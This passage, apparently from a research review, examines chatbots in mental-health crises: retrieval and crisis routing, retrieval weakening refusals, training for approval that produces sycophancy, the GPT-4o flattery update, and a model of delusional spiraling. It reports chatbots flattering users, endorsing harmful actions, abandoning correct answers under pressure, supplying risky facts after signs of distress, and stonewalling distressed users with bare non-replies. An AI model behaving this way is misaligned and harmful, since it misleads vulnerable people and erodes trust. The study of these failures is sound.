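| Full system | 4.59 | 4.14 | 4.61 |
| Without retrieval | 4.21 | 3.40 | 4.10 |
| Without crisis routing | 4.38 | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Language model alone | 4.09 | 3.10 | 3.25 |

The preprint attributes clinical fidelity to retrieval and safety to routing. Those are the largest effects, since removing retrieval lowers fidelity by 0.74 points and removing routing lowers safety by 0.89 points. But each part affects both scores. Removing retrieval also lowers safety by 0.51 points, which is evidence that documents make replies safer as well as better informed.

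Routing matters more than documents in an emergency. The version with routing but no documents scored 4.10 for safety, while the version with documents but no routing scored 3.72. According to the preprint, removing the router harmed replies most in scenarios about suicidal thoughts. The model could still draw on clinical guidelines there, but its replies sounded sympathetic without the urgency that the situation called for. The retriever may have contributed to this by failing to find the guidance on suicide.

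Fixed routing also makes mistakes. In ten English scenarios, the router flagged a crisis where there was none. In one, a person wrote that they thought a lot about death but clearly said they didn't want to die and weren't suicidal. The system told them they might be at immediate risk and should contact emergency services. The judge model scored that reply zero on every measure, and the preprint acknowledges that it would probably damage a real therapeutic relationship. Gupta and colleagues leave this kind of harm out of their argument for false alarms.

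A language model produced all of these scores, and no clinicians checked them. The scenarios were written records, so nobody saw how a distressed person would react to the replies.

*When Retrieval Helps* (Kim and Choi, 2026) examines whether a system should retrieve documents for every question. Kim and Choi fine-tuned a small open model from Google's Gemma family, training it further on counselling questions and answers. They then ran it in three ways: with no documents, with three passages for every question, and with passages only when the question seemed to need them. The passages came from 40 public documents about coping, mental-health conditions and safety.

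In the selective version, the model first drafts a reply without documents. It then rates from 1 to 5 how much the question calls for information ($u_{\text{info}}$) and for advice on coping ($u_{\text{cope}}$), and how much the draft needs to be more specific ($u_{\text{spec}}$). The system retrieves documents if

$$\max(u_{\text{info}}, u_{\text{cope}}) \ge 4 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{u_{\text{info}}+u_{\text{cope}}+u_{\text{spec}}}{3} \ge 3.25$$

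It also retrieves safety documents whenever a fixed rule detects a sensitive topic such as suicide, abuse or unsafe use of medication.

On 100 questions from real patients, retrieving documents every time barely changed the average scores, raising specificity from 3.92 to 3.97 and lowering overall quality from 4.15 to 4.12. The effect was larger on 120 questions that experts had written to provoke six kinds of failure. Retrieval raised the average failure rate from 2.5% to 9.2%, or from three bad replies to eleven if the questions were divided evenly among the six kinds. Failures related to therapy rose from 10% to 40%, and unfounded assumptions about the user rose from none to 10%.

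Oh and colleagues think the documents pushed the model towards advice that was too directive and too clinical, which fits the pattern of failures. A leaflet about panic has no information about the person asking, so a model that relies on it may assume the person has panic attacks and tell them how to treat the attacks. That reply can be wrong for the person even if the leaflet is accurate.

The selective system avoided the extra failures mainly by rarely retrieving documents. It retrieved for only 9% of the patient questions and 7.5% of the difficult ones, and its failure rate stayed at 2.5%. With a looser rule, it retrieved for 43.3% of the difficult questions, and the failure rate rose to 4.2%.

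Human experts also reviewed a small set of replies. They raised a concern about safety or professional boundaries in 12 replies from the system that always retrieved documents, 10 from the system that retrieved selectively, and 9 from the system that never retrieved. Yet they chose the always-retrieving system's reply as the best 5 times, compared with 4 for the system that never retrieved and 7 for the selective system. These numbers are so small that a few different judgments could reverse the order.

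The original Gemma model, before fine-tuning, had no failures on the 120 difficult questions. It also scored 4.39 for overall quality, higher than every tuned version, although it gave medical advice in 4% of its answers to patients. So training on counselling data lowered average quality more than retrieval did. Oh and colleagues show that retrieval can make an already weakened model worse, but they did not test it on the untuned model, so its effect on one that had not been weakened remains unknown.

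### When a correct answer does harm

In the Raine complaint, much of the alleged harm came from accurate technical answers to a boy who had said he was suicidal. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of the same failure under controlled conditions. The team wrote ten test messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive or compulsive behaviour. A psychiatrist on the team based the messages on common clinical patterns.

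For suicidal thoughts, one message contained a sign of distress followed by a factual question. The question is harmless by itself, and any reference work could answer it, but after a sign of distress it suggests that the person may be looking for a way to hurt themselves. Several chatbots only answered the question. GPT-4o expressed sympathy and suggested contacting a mental health professional, then supplied the facts.

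That reply would score well on most of the usual measures. Its facts would pass a source check, it acknowledges the person's feelings, and it contains a safety intervention. But it answers the question before finding out why the person asked, and only a measure such as Aquilina and colleagues' score for enabling harm would detect that mistake.

Adding a retriever to such a system could make its reply safer or more harmful, because this message contains both a factual question and signs of distress. If the search matches the question, the model gets the answer and nothing to indicate why it should withhold it. If the search matches the distress, the model may get guidance on responding to suicide risk and a reason to ask about safety. The result would depend on the message's wording and the contents of the collection.

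Moore and colleagues gave models the right guidance without using a retriever. They reviewed ten clinical documents, summarised what these say about good therapy, and put the summary in the models' standing instructions. The guidance included not enabling suicidal thoughts and not colluding with delusions. The researchers report that this improved the replies dramatically. This is good evidence for the opposing claim, since it shows that clinical text in the prompt can change how a model treats a distressed person.

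Even with those instructions, every model responded appropriately less than 80% of the time overall. The rate was around 80% for suicidal thoughts and near 100% for mania, but for delusions it was only about 45% for GPT-4o and the largest Llama model. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. Larger models did no better overall than smaller ones in the same family, although the largest Llama model supplied the facts on the factual question and the smaller Llama models did not.

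Moore and colleagues also tested five commercial chatbots that people use for therapy. These responded appropriately about half the time, and two of them supplied the facts after the sign of distress. The researchers couldn't see or change the instructions behind these products, and had only ten replies from each.

The guidance also told the models not to stigmatise people with mental illness. In a separate experiment, the researchers described fictional people and asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with them. GPT-4o still gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama model 75% of the time. This is another case in which models had the right principle in their prompt and did not apply it, though survey answers may not predict how a model would treat a user.

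Ten messages are too few to rank chatbots, and Moore and colleagues say they did not intend a benchmark. In some runs they added a test message to the transcript of a real therapy session, where it could seem out of place. The models are also old, and newer ones may have learned to recognise a factual question that follows a sign of distress. Multi-turn tests are harder because the sign of distress may come many messages before the question.

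A chatbot that makes only true statements can still mislead someone by choosing which truths to tell, as researchers have shown in a simulation.

### What documents do to refusals

Most current models are trained to refuse openly dangerous requests, but retrieval can weaken that refusal. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A separate model judged whether each reply was unsafe. Eight of the 11 models became much less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

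The obvious explanation is that the search had found dangerous articles, but that accounts for only a small part of the increase. In 94.7% of cases, the five paragraphs contained no harmful answer to the question. When the paragraphs were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave an unsafe reply 7.9% of the time, and when they were unsafe it did so 31.5% of the time. Combining the two gives the overall rate:

$$0.947 \times 0.079 + 0.053 \times 0.315 \approx 0.075 + 0.017 = 0.092$$

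Of the model's unsafe replies, 81.8% came after it had read harmless text.

An and colleagues read a sample of these replies and found that the model sometimes turned a harmless document's account of how to prevent something into advice on how to do it. At other times it added dangerous information from its own training, although its instructions were to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training is partly responsible. Models learn to refuse in conversations without documents, and answering from a set of sources may be different enough that this training doesn't carry over.

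The effect varied between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe replies changed little, from 0.3% without documents to 0.7% with safe ones. Gemma-7B also looked safe, but because it was poor at finding answers in documents and often refused even harmless questions. A developer who tested only its refusals could mistake these weaknesses for caution.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a later benchmark, separates the possible causes more carefully. It tests five small open models on 346 harmful questions, including 20 about suicide and 20 about self-harm, under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

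| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The second column shows that the models gave far more correct answers with retrieval. Correct answers are the harmful outcome in this test, though they would be a success on an ordinary test of question answering. Three other models separately judged whether each reply was unsafe. Their judgments followed a similar pattern, with the most unsafe replies when a source contained the answer. Ministral and Qwen also became more willing to answer questions about suicide and self-harm, while the other three models tested stayed relatively safe on those subjects.

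The effect of related documents on safety varied by model. With them, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many unsafe replies as without documents, or fewer. Phi gave slightly more, and Qwen clearly more. In one case, Qwen refused a question when it had no documents. When given related ones, it noted that they did not contain the information and then answered from its own knowledge. This is the second behaviour An and colleagues describe.

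The two studies disagree about how harmless documents on a dangerous topic affect Llama. They used different versions of the model and different judges, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser screened the documents more strictly, keeping a question only if a check had found no answer to it in the related documents. Some of the paragraphs that An and colleagues counted as safe may have contained useful hints. Still, Qwen's behaviour shows that the effect occurs in at least some models. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that even pages warning against a harmful act increased compliance by 25% on average compared with no retrieval.

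Most of the models in these experiments are small, and several are old. Newer and larger models refuse harmful requests more reliably, but *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 18.1% of harmful requests involving images when it could use tools, compared with 13.6% when it could not. Tool use covers more than document retrieval, so this is only indirect evidence that the problem persists.

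Crisis conversations also differ from these tests, which consist of blunt requests for dangerous information that a person in distress may never make. The results apply most directly to users who do ask, as Adam Raine allegedly did, and to chatbots that can search the web or an encyclopaedia. Searching only a small clinical collection avoids much of the danger, but even that collection has to include some facts a person could misuse, because patients and clinicians need them.

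### Refusing without helping

All five models in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark gave the fewest unsafe replies when given random documents, partly because they often refused when they couldn't find an answer. The researchers distinguish this from refusing because a request is dangerous, and compare two replies by Phi to the same question. Without documents, Phi refused, explained that the request was inappropriate, and suggested contacting the authorities or a support organisation. With random documents, it refused, saying the documents did not cover the subject.

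Both replies withhold the information, so both can pass a safety test, but only the first includes a suggestion of help for a person in crisis. A strict rule to answer only from the documents can therefore remove the most useful part of a refusal.

The same rule can leave people without a reply when they have asked for nothing dangerous. The counselling system in *Deterministic Retrieval-Grounded Language Models for Clinical Counseling* does not write anything it can't ground. In 43 of the 1,895 scenarios, its retriever found no passage close enough to the message, and the system answered "Insufficient local data to formulate response." This was especially likely with long, complicated stories and in first sessions, when people describe their history and symptoms all at once. One person who wrote about the sudden end of their marriage received that sentence, although the manuals included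 guidance on grief.

That sentence would pass a grounding test, but it is a rebuff to someone whose marriage has just ended. The preprint describes such non-replies as worse than a cautious but empathic acknowledgment. It proposes a fallback that lets the model write a safe, sympathetic reply when the retriever finds nothing.

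## How training for approval produces validation

When no document can settle what a chatbot should write, its reply depends on how it was trained. Developers shape these replies partly by rewarding the ones people like.

### How preferences become a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works like this:

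1. People read two replies to the same message and choose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any reply, so that the replies people would choose get higher scores.
3. The chatbot writes replies to a large number of messages, and the reward model scores them.
4. Training adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

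This process can produce flattery even if nobody involved wants it, because the people who compare the replies see only the text. They don't find out whether the user later called a doctor or stopped speaking to their family, so they can't reward a reply for what it led to.

A simplified reward $R$ has two parts, accuracy $A$ and approval $P$, each with a weight:

$$R = w_A A + w_P P$$

Training favours whichever reply scores higher, so the difference between two replies is what counts:

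$$\Delta R = w_A\,\Delta A + w_P\,\Delta P$$

In an invented example, training gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and approval a weight of 0.2. A user insists that it is safe to stop a medicine overnight. Correcting the user scores 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for approval, a weighted total of 0.86. Agreeing scores 0 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval, a total of 0.18, so training favours the correction.

Now the user asks whether it is brave to cut off their family. One reply calls it brave, and the other asks what has been happening at home. Neither reply makes a claim that can be checked, so the difference in accuracy, $\Delta A$, is zero. If the approval scores are again 0.9 and 0.3, the reply that calls it brave scores 0.12 higher overall. Raising the weight on accuracy can't change the result, because the weight is multiplied by $\Delta A$.

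Real rewards have more than two parts. A safety term could favour the question about home, as could raters who know what a person in crisis needs. Without something like these, the choice between the two replies depends on approval alone.

### Where the finding comes from

Ajeya Cotra raised the idea that models might learn to please their raters in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that models tended to repeat the views of users who had described themselves. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, then found the same tendency in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and looked for its cause in the training data.

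The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer, even tentatively, reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

To find out what people had been rewarding, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which was closer to the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature counted:

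$$p(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

The value $\phi_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on which reply has more of feature $i$, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much people care about that feature, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of people's choices.

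Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win, and no single feature moved the probability by more than about six points. Agreement therefore has only a modest effect in any one comparison. But if two replies are equally truthful, the truthfulness feature is zero and drops out of the sum, as accuracy does in the simplified reward.

Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model behind Claude 2 to compare replies that corrected a misconception with replies that persuasively agreed with it. The model scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher in 45% of cases. Good explanations evidently help accurate replies score better, which is a reason to give chatbots better material.

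Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning with this reward model, but two forms decreased when the researchers used it only to pick the best of several replies. The language model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't be the only cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

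The update had added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the simplified reward, the weight on approval had gone up relative to everything else. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

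OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the update's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because the users liked it, but user approval is a poor measure of whether a model is sycophantic.

The update can't explain ChatGPT's alleged behavior in the best-documented lawsuit, because Adam Raine died almost two weeks before its release. Christian Faith Madison died more than a month after OpenAI restored a version it called more balanced. If the allegations in those suits are true, earlier or restored versions of ChatGPT also endorsed dangerous beliefs and plans.

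### Agreement about facts

Sycophancy is easiest to measure when a question has a correct answer. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) asks a model questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputes its answers. The objections escalate from a simple contradiction to an appeal to authority, then a justification, and finally a citation.

*PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark, reports that SycEval found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, and that most of the changes went from a wrong answer to a right one. So when a model gives way to a user, it often corrects a mistake. The worrying changes are those from right to wrong, and SycEval also found that rebuttals with citations were the most likely to cause them. *FIGS* (2026), a newer test of sycophancy over several turns, reports that those citations were fabricated.

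In this test, an apparent source made models less accurate, which is a problem for the view that sources are enough. A person with a delusion may paste in articles or calculations that seem to support it, and a chatbot that defers to citations could be more likely to agree. A system that accepts only its own documents has an advantage here because it can disregard references outside them.

A model may also have the right answer and still not give it. In another of Sharma and colleagues' tests, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants could all name the real poet when asked directly, yet they often analysed the poem as the wrong poet's work without correcting the user.

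Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for this effect inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate its likely answer at each one. Wang and colleagues compared runs with and without a user's opinion and found that the opinion overrode learned knowledge in the deeper layers. A plain statement of opinion was enough to cause this, and telling the model that the user was a beginner or an expert made little difference.

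If a model has learned the right answer but gives the user's opinion instead, supplying the same fact again may not solve the problem. Retrieval could still reduce sycophancy, since a document in the prompt may influence a model more than something it learned in training. But a developer can't assume that a model with access to a fact will stick to it.

### Agreement about people

Most people who want advice describe a quarrel or a decision and ask whether they were right, rather than stating a claim that anyone could look up. Social sycophancy is harder to detect in these conversations because the model can flatter the user's actions or self-image without making a factual error.

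*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' replies to 3,027 open-ended requests for advice with answers from people online. It measured how often the replies protected the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves that people want to maintain in front of others. A reply can do this by affirming the person or by avoiding anything that might challenge them. The models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

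These gaps arise partly because people on internet forums can be blunt. A second test avoids that problem. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case, readers had sided with the poster. GPT-4o then retold each story from the other party's point of view. In 48% of the conflicts, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

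That result doesn't depend on whose moral standards are correct, because a consistent adviser would not clear both sides. Users rarely notice the inconsistency because each person sees only the reply to their own version, and that reply can seem fair and well considered.

The benchmark also includes 3,777 statements with an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases. The statement might be true, but a model that accepts it straight away has taken a position on someone it has no information about. The suit over Alice Carrier's death alleges that ChatGPT went further and criticised her partner.

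A model's behaviour on facts is a poor guide to its behaviour on these questions. The benchmark's first version, *Social Sycophancy* (2025), found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of eight models, although SycEval had ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of those it tested. The two tendencies may not have a common basis inside a model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that agreement on facts and agreement on opinions had similar internal representations in one Gemma model but more distinct ones in a Llama model. Training a model to hold firm on facts might therefore do little to improve its advice about a marriage.

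### What affirmation does to the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether this kind of agreement changes what people do. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed a user's actions. On open-ended questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. The paper's text gives the gap as 48% more, but its chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and The Decoder, a technology news site, also reports the gap in percentage points.

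The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of Reddit posts where readers had agreed that the writer was at fault. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included deception, forgery and self-harm. The rates for the open-ended questions and the harmful actions cover only replies that clearly took a side, which were fewer than a third of a typical model's replies to them.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

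After the live chat, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where ratings of being in the right were 43% to 62% higher and willingness to repair the relationship was 21% to 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

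Participants still preferred the affirming replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the affirming model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such replies let people keep a good opinion of themselves without having to change anything. Many participants called the affirming model "objective", "fair" or "honest", and seem to have taken its agreement as an independent judgment that they were right.

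The affirming replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which is probably part of why users felt so sure of themselves.

Friendly and neutral replies affected these judgments in much the same way if both endorsed the user's behaviour, and telling participants that the reply came from an AI did not protect them. The harm appears to come from the endorsement itself, so making a chatbot sound more clinical would not be enough to prevent it.

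The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They also dealt with everyday conflicts and measured people's intentions after a single conversation. In a crisis the stakes are higher, and the conversations may go on for months. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone talks to a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Repeated agreement can also feed a delusional spiral, which researchers have modelled mathematically.

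### How much of this comes from human preferences

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that raters' preference for affirmation only partly explains why chatbots validate users.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large datasets of human choices between replies for Meta. They counted how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one, and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement was in cases where the user was right.

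The datasets differed most when agreeing with the user was a mistake. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How much people favour agreement therefore depends on whom a developer asks and how, and public voting looks like a bad way to choose replies about someone's relationships.

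In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The table shows averages across the three models.

| Test | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer (SycEval) | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
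| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Training also made the models less likely to abandon a correct answer, but much more likely to side with the user on opinions and personal matters.

For two of the models, the last stage of training rewarded answers that software can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems. One of them, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time before that stage and 93.5% afterwards. One model is weak evidence, but in this case rewarding correct answers did not reduce agreement with opinions, which software cannot verify.

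Human approval may still have played a part earlier. OpenAI says that the example answers it uses in supervised fine-tuning come from people or from existing models. If an existing model has learned to please its users, a new model can learn to do the same by imitating its answers. Yang and colleagues found that the four training datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy were all sets of example answers.

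The reward also failed to remove sycophancy from Claude 2. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have done so. The simplified reward is therefore a better explanation of why validation survives training than of where it first comes from.

### Training for warmth

Many developers want their chatbots to sound friendly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) presents an experiment showing that this can do harm. The researchers had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer versions. The fine-tuning used no human raters or reward model, so any change came from imitation alone.

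The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They then added personal remarks or wrong beliefs to the questions.

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 points |
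| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, higher than these averages. Even these averages are substantial, because the original models were wrong on only 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models to be terse and neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused most of the warm models' additional errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

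These errors are factual, and they are the strongest evidence in the sycophancy research for grounding. The warm models did worst when users were sad, which is when a chatbot's medical answers may matter most. Retrieved documents might well have corrected many of the errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models none, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

Warmth had no effect on people's judgments in the Science experiments because the researchers changed only the tone and kept the endorsement the same. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, training models to sound warmer also changed what they endorsed. A developer who trains a model only to sound friendlier may therefore also make it more likely to agree with users.

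### Newer models

Most of these measurements are of models that developers have since replaced. The newest model in the ELEPHANT comparison is GPT-5, from 2025, and some of its replies are good. When a user called his girlfriend a psycho, it suggested looking at specific behaviour instead of labels and asked what had been happening. One sensible reply isn't enough to tell how often a model gives them, and the averages across 11 older models don't show how the chatbots of December 2026 would score.

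Chatbots increasingly remember their users, and more recent evidence suggests that this adds to the pressure to agree. In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invite agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by about seven points. Earlier conversation that revealed something personal also increased it, even if it came from a different user, while long text with no personal content slightly reduced it. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. This matters in crisis conversations because people in distress may have told the chatbot a great deal about themselves.

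### When validation helps

One argument for validation is that users like it. Participants in the Science experiments rated the affirming replies as better, and Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from people who had come to depend on GPT-4o. Anat Perry, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on the experiments, told Scientific American that a chatbot's flattery "makes us feel good". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in their ELEPHANT work that validation may comfort some people even though it misleads others.

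Comfort matters to a person in crisis, because someone who feels dismissed may stop talking before anyone asks about their safety. But users' reports are better evidence of how a reply felt than of whether it helped. For example, the participants who called the affirming chatbot fair were also less willing to apologise.

Good care includes emotional validation and avoids belief validation, but a reward model trained on people's choices loses that distinction. Suppose a rater prefers a reply that says "that sounds exhausting, and you're right to cut them off" to one that offers neither sympathy nor agreement. The choice doesn't show whether the rater liked the sympathy or the agreement, so the reward model may learn to reward both. A developer who wants to reward only the sympathy has to give raters a third reply that is just as kind but doesn't endorse cutting anyone off.

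Tests of sycophancy can also blur this distinction. ELEPHANT counts a reply as more sycophantic if it acknowledges the user's feelings, so a good crisis counsellor would get a higher sycophancy score on that part of the test. In an experiment for *FIGS*, researchers had GPT-5.6-Luna write replies to get the lowest possible ELEPHANT scores. The replies also passed the *FIGS* test for sycophancy, but they were cold, and most failed its separate test for an appropriate amount of validation.

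## How true statements can confirm a false belief

On most subjects, a chatbot could make far more true statements than fit in one reply. A grounding rule limits it to supported statements but doesn't determine which ones it chooses. A chatbot whose training rewarded agreement may favour those that agree with the user. A possible example is the chatbot's remark, alleged in the Raine complaint, that many anxious people find solace in imagining a way out.

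Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to find out whether this kind of selection can produce a delusional spiral, a conversation in which a user's confidence in a false belief rises turn by turn. (They are not the team behind *TherapyProbe*.)

### The model

The model concerns a single fact about the world, $H$, which is either 0 or 1. In the paper's example, vaccines are either dangerous ($H=0$) or safe ($H=1$). The truth is $H=1$, but the user starts out undecided and gives each possibility a 50% chance. Each round of conversation has four steps:

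1. The user voices an opinion about $H$, drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks at $k$ data points that bear on the question. Some of them may point to the wrong answer.
3. The bot reports one data point.
4. The user revises her belief.

She does this by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. For a reported data point $d$, it gives

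$$\frac{P(H=0\mid d)}{P(H=1\mid d)}=\frac{P(d\mid H=0)}{P(d\mid H=1)}\times\frac{P(H=0)}{P(H=1)}$$

The last fraction is her odds on the false belief before hearing $d$, and the left side is her odds afterwards. Her only mistake in reasoning is assuming that the bot chooses its data points at random.

An impartial bot picks a data point at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, whether or not it is true. A truthful sycophant (the paper calls it "factual") has the same aim but can report only data points it has seen. Chandra and colleagues intend it to represent a chatbot that retrieves and cites documents, but whose training still rewarded approval. The sycophancy rate, $\pi$, is the probability that a bot behaves sycophantically in a given round; otherwise it acts impartially.

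Suppose a chatbot has two data points for the day, a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. The user says she has doubts about the flu shot. An impartial bot is equally likely to mention either item. A sycophantic bot that can only say true things mentions the allergic reaction. A sycophantic bot that can also make things up may do the same, or may falsely claim that the study found a link.

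None of these bots is trying to convince the user that vaccines are dangerous. If she said they were safe, a sycophantic bot would support that belief instead.

### A worked example

In the paper's simulations, the bot receives two data points per round, each with a 3/5 chance of favouring the truth. The hand calculation below uses those values to show roughly how a spiral happens. It is an illustration, not a result from the paper.

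A data point that favours the truth is 1.5 times as likely if $H=1$ as if $H=0$, because 3/5 divided by 2/5 is 1.5. Each reported fact therefore shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, either towards the truth or away from it. If she voices the false belief in every round, an impartial bot reports a fact that supports that belief 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant lacks such a fact only if both data points favour the truth, which happens with probability $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, so it reports one 64% of the time.

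| Bot | Chance of reporting a fact that supports the false belief | Average drift per round |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 0.20 facts toward the truth |
| Truthful sycophant | 64% | 0.28 facts toward the falsehood |

If the bot is sycophantic only some of the time, the average drift toward the falsehood is

$$0.28\pi-0.20(1-\pi)=0.48\pi-0.20$$

This is zero when $\pi$ is about 0.42. Above that rate, a bot that never states a falsehood moves this user away from the truth on average. She reaches 99% confidence in the false belief once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it, since $1.5^{12}$ is about 130 and odds of 130 to 1 are just over 99%. At $\pi=1$ that takes about 43 rounds. Chandra and colleagues estimate $\pi$ for real chatbots at roughly 50% to 70%, but they base this on SycEval, where most of the changed answers were corrections.

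The user is less stubborn in the model than in the illustration. She starts undecided and voices the true belief about half the time. A truthful sycophant then supports the truth 84% of the time. At the start of the conversation, these effects together produce a drift of 0.20 facts toward the truth, the same as with an impartial bot.

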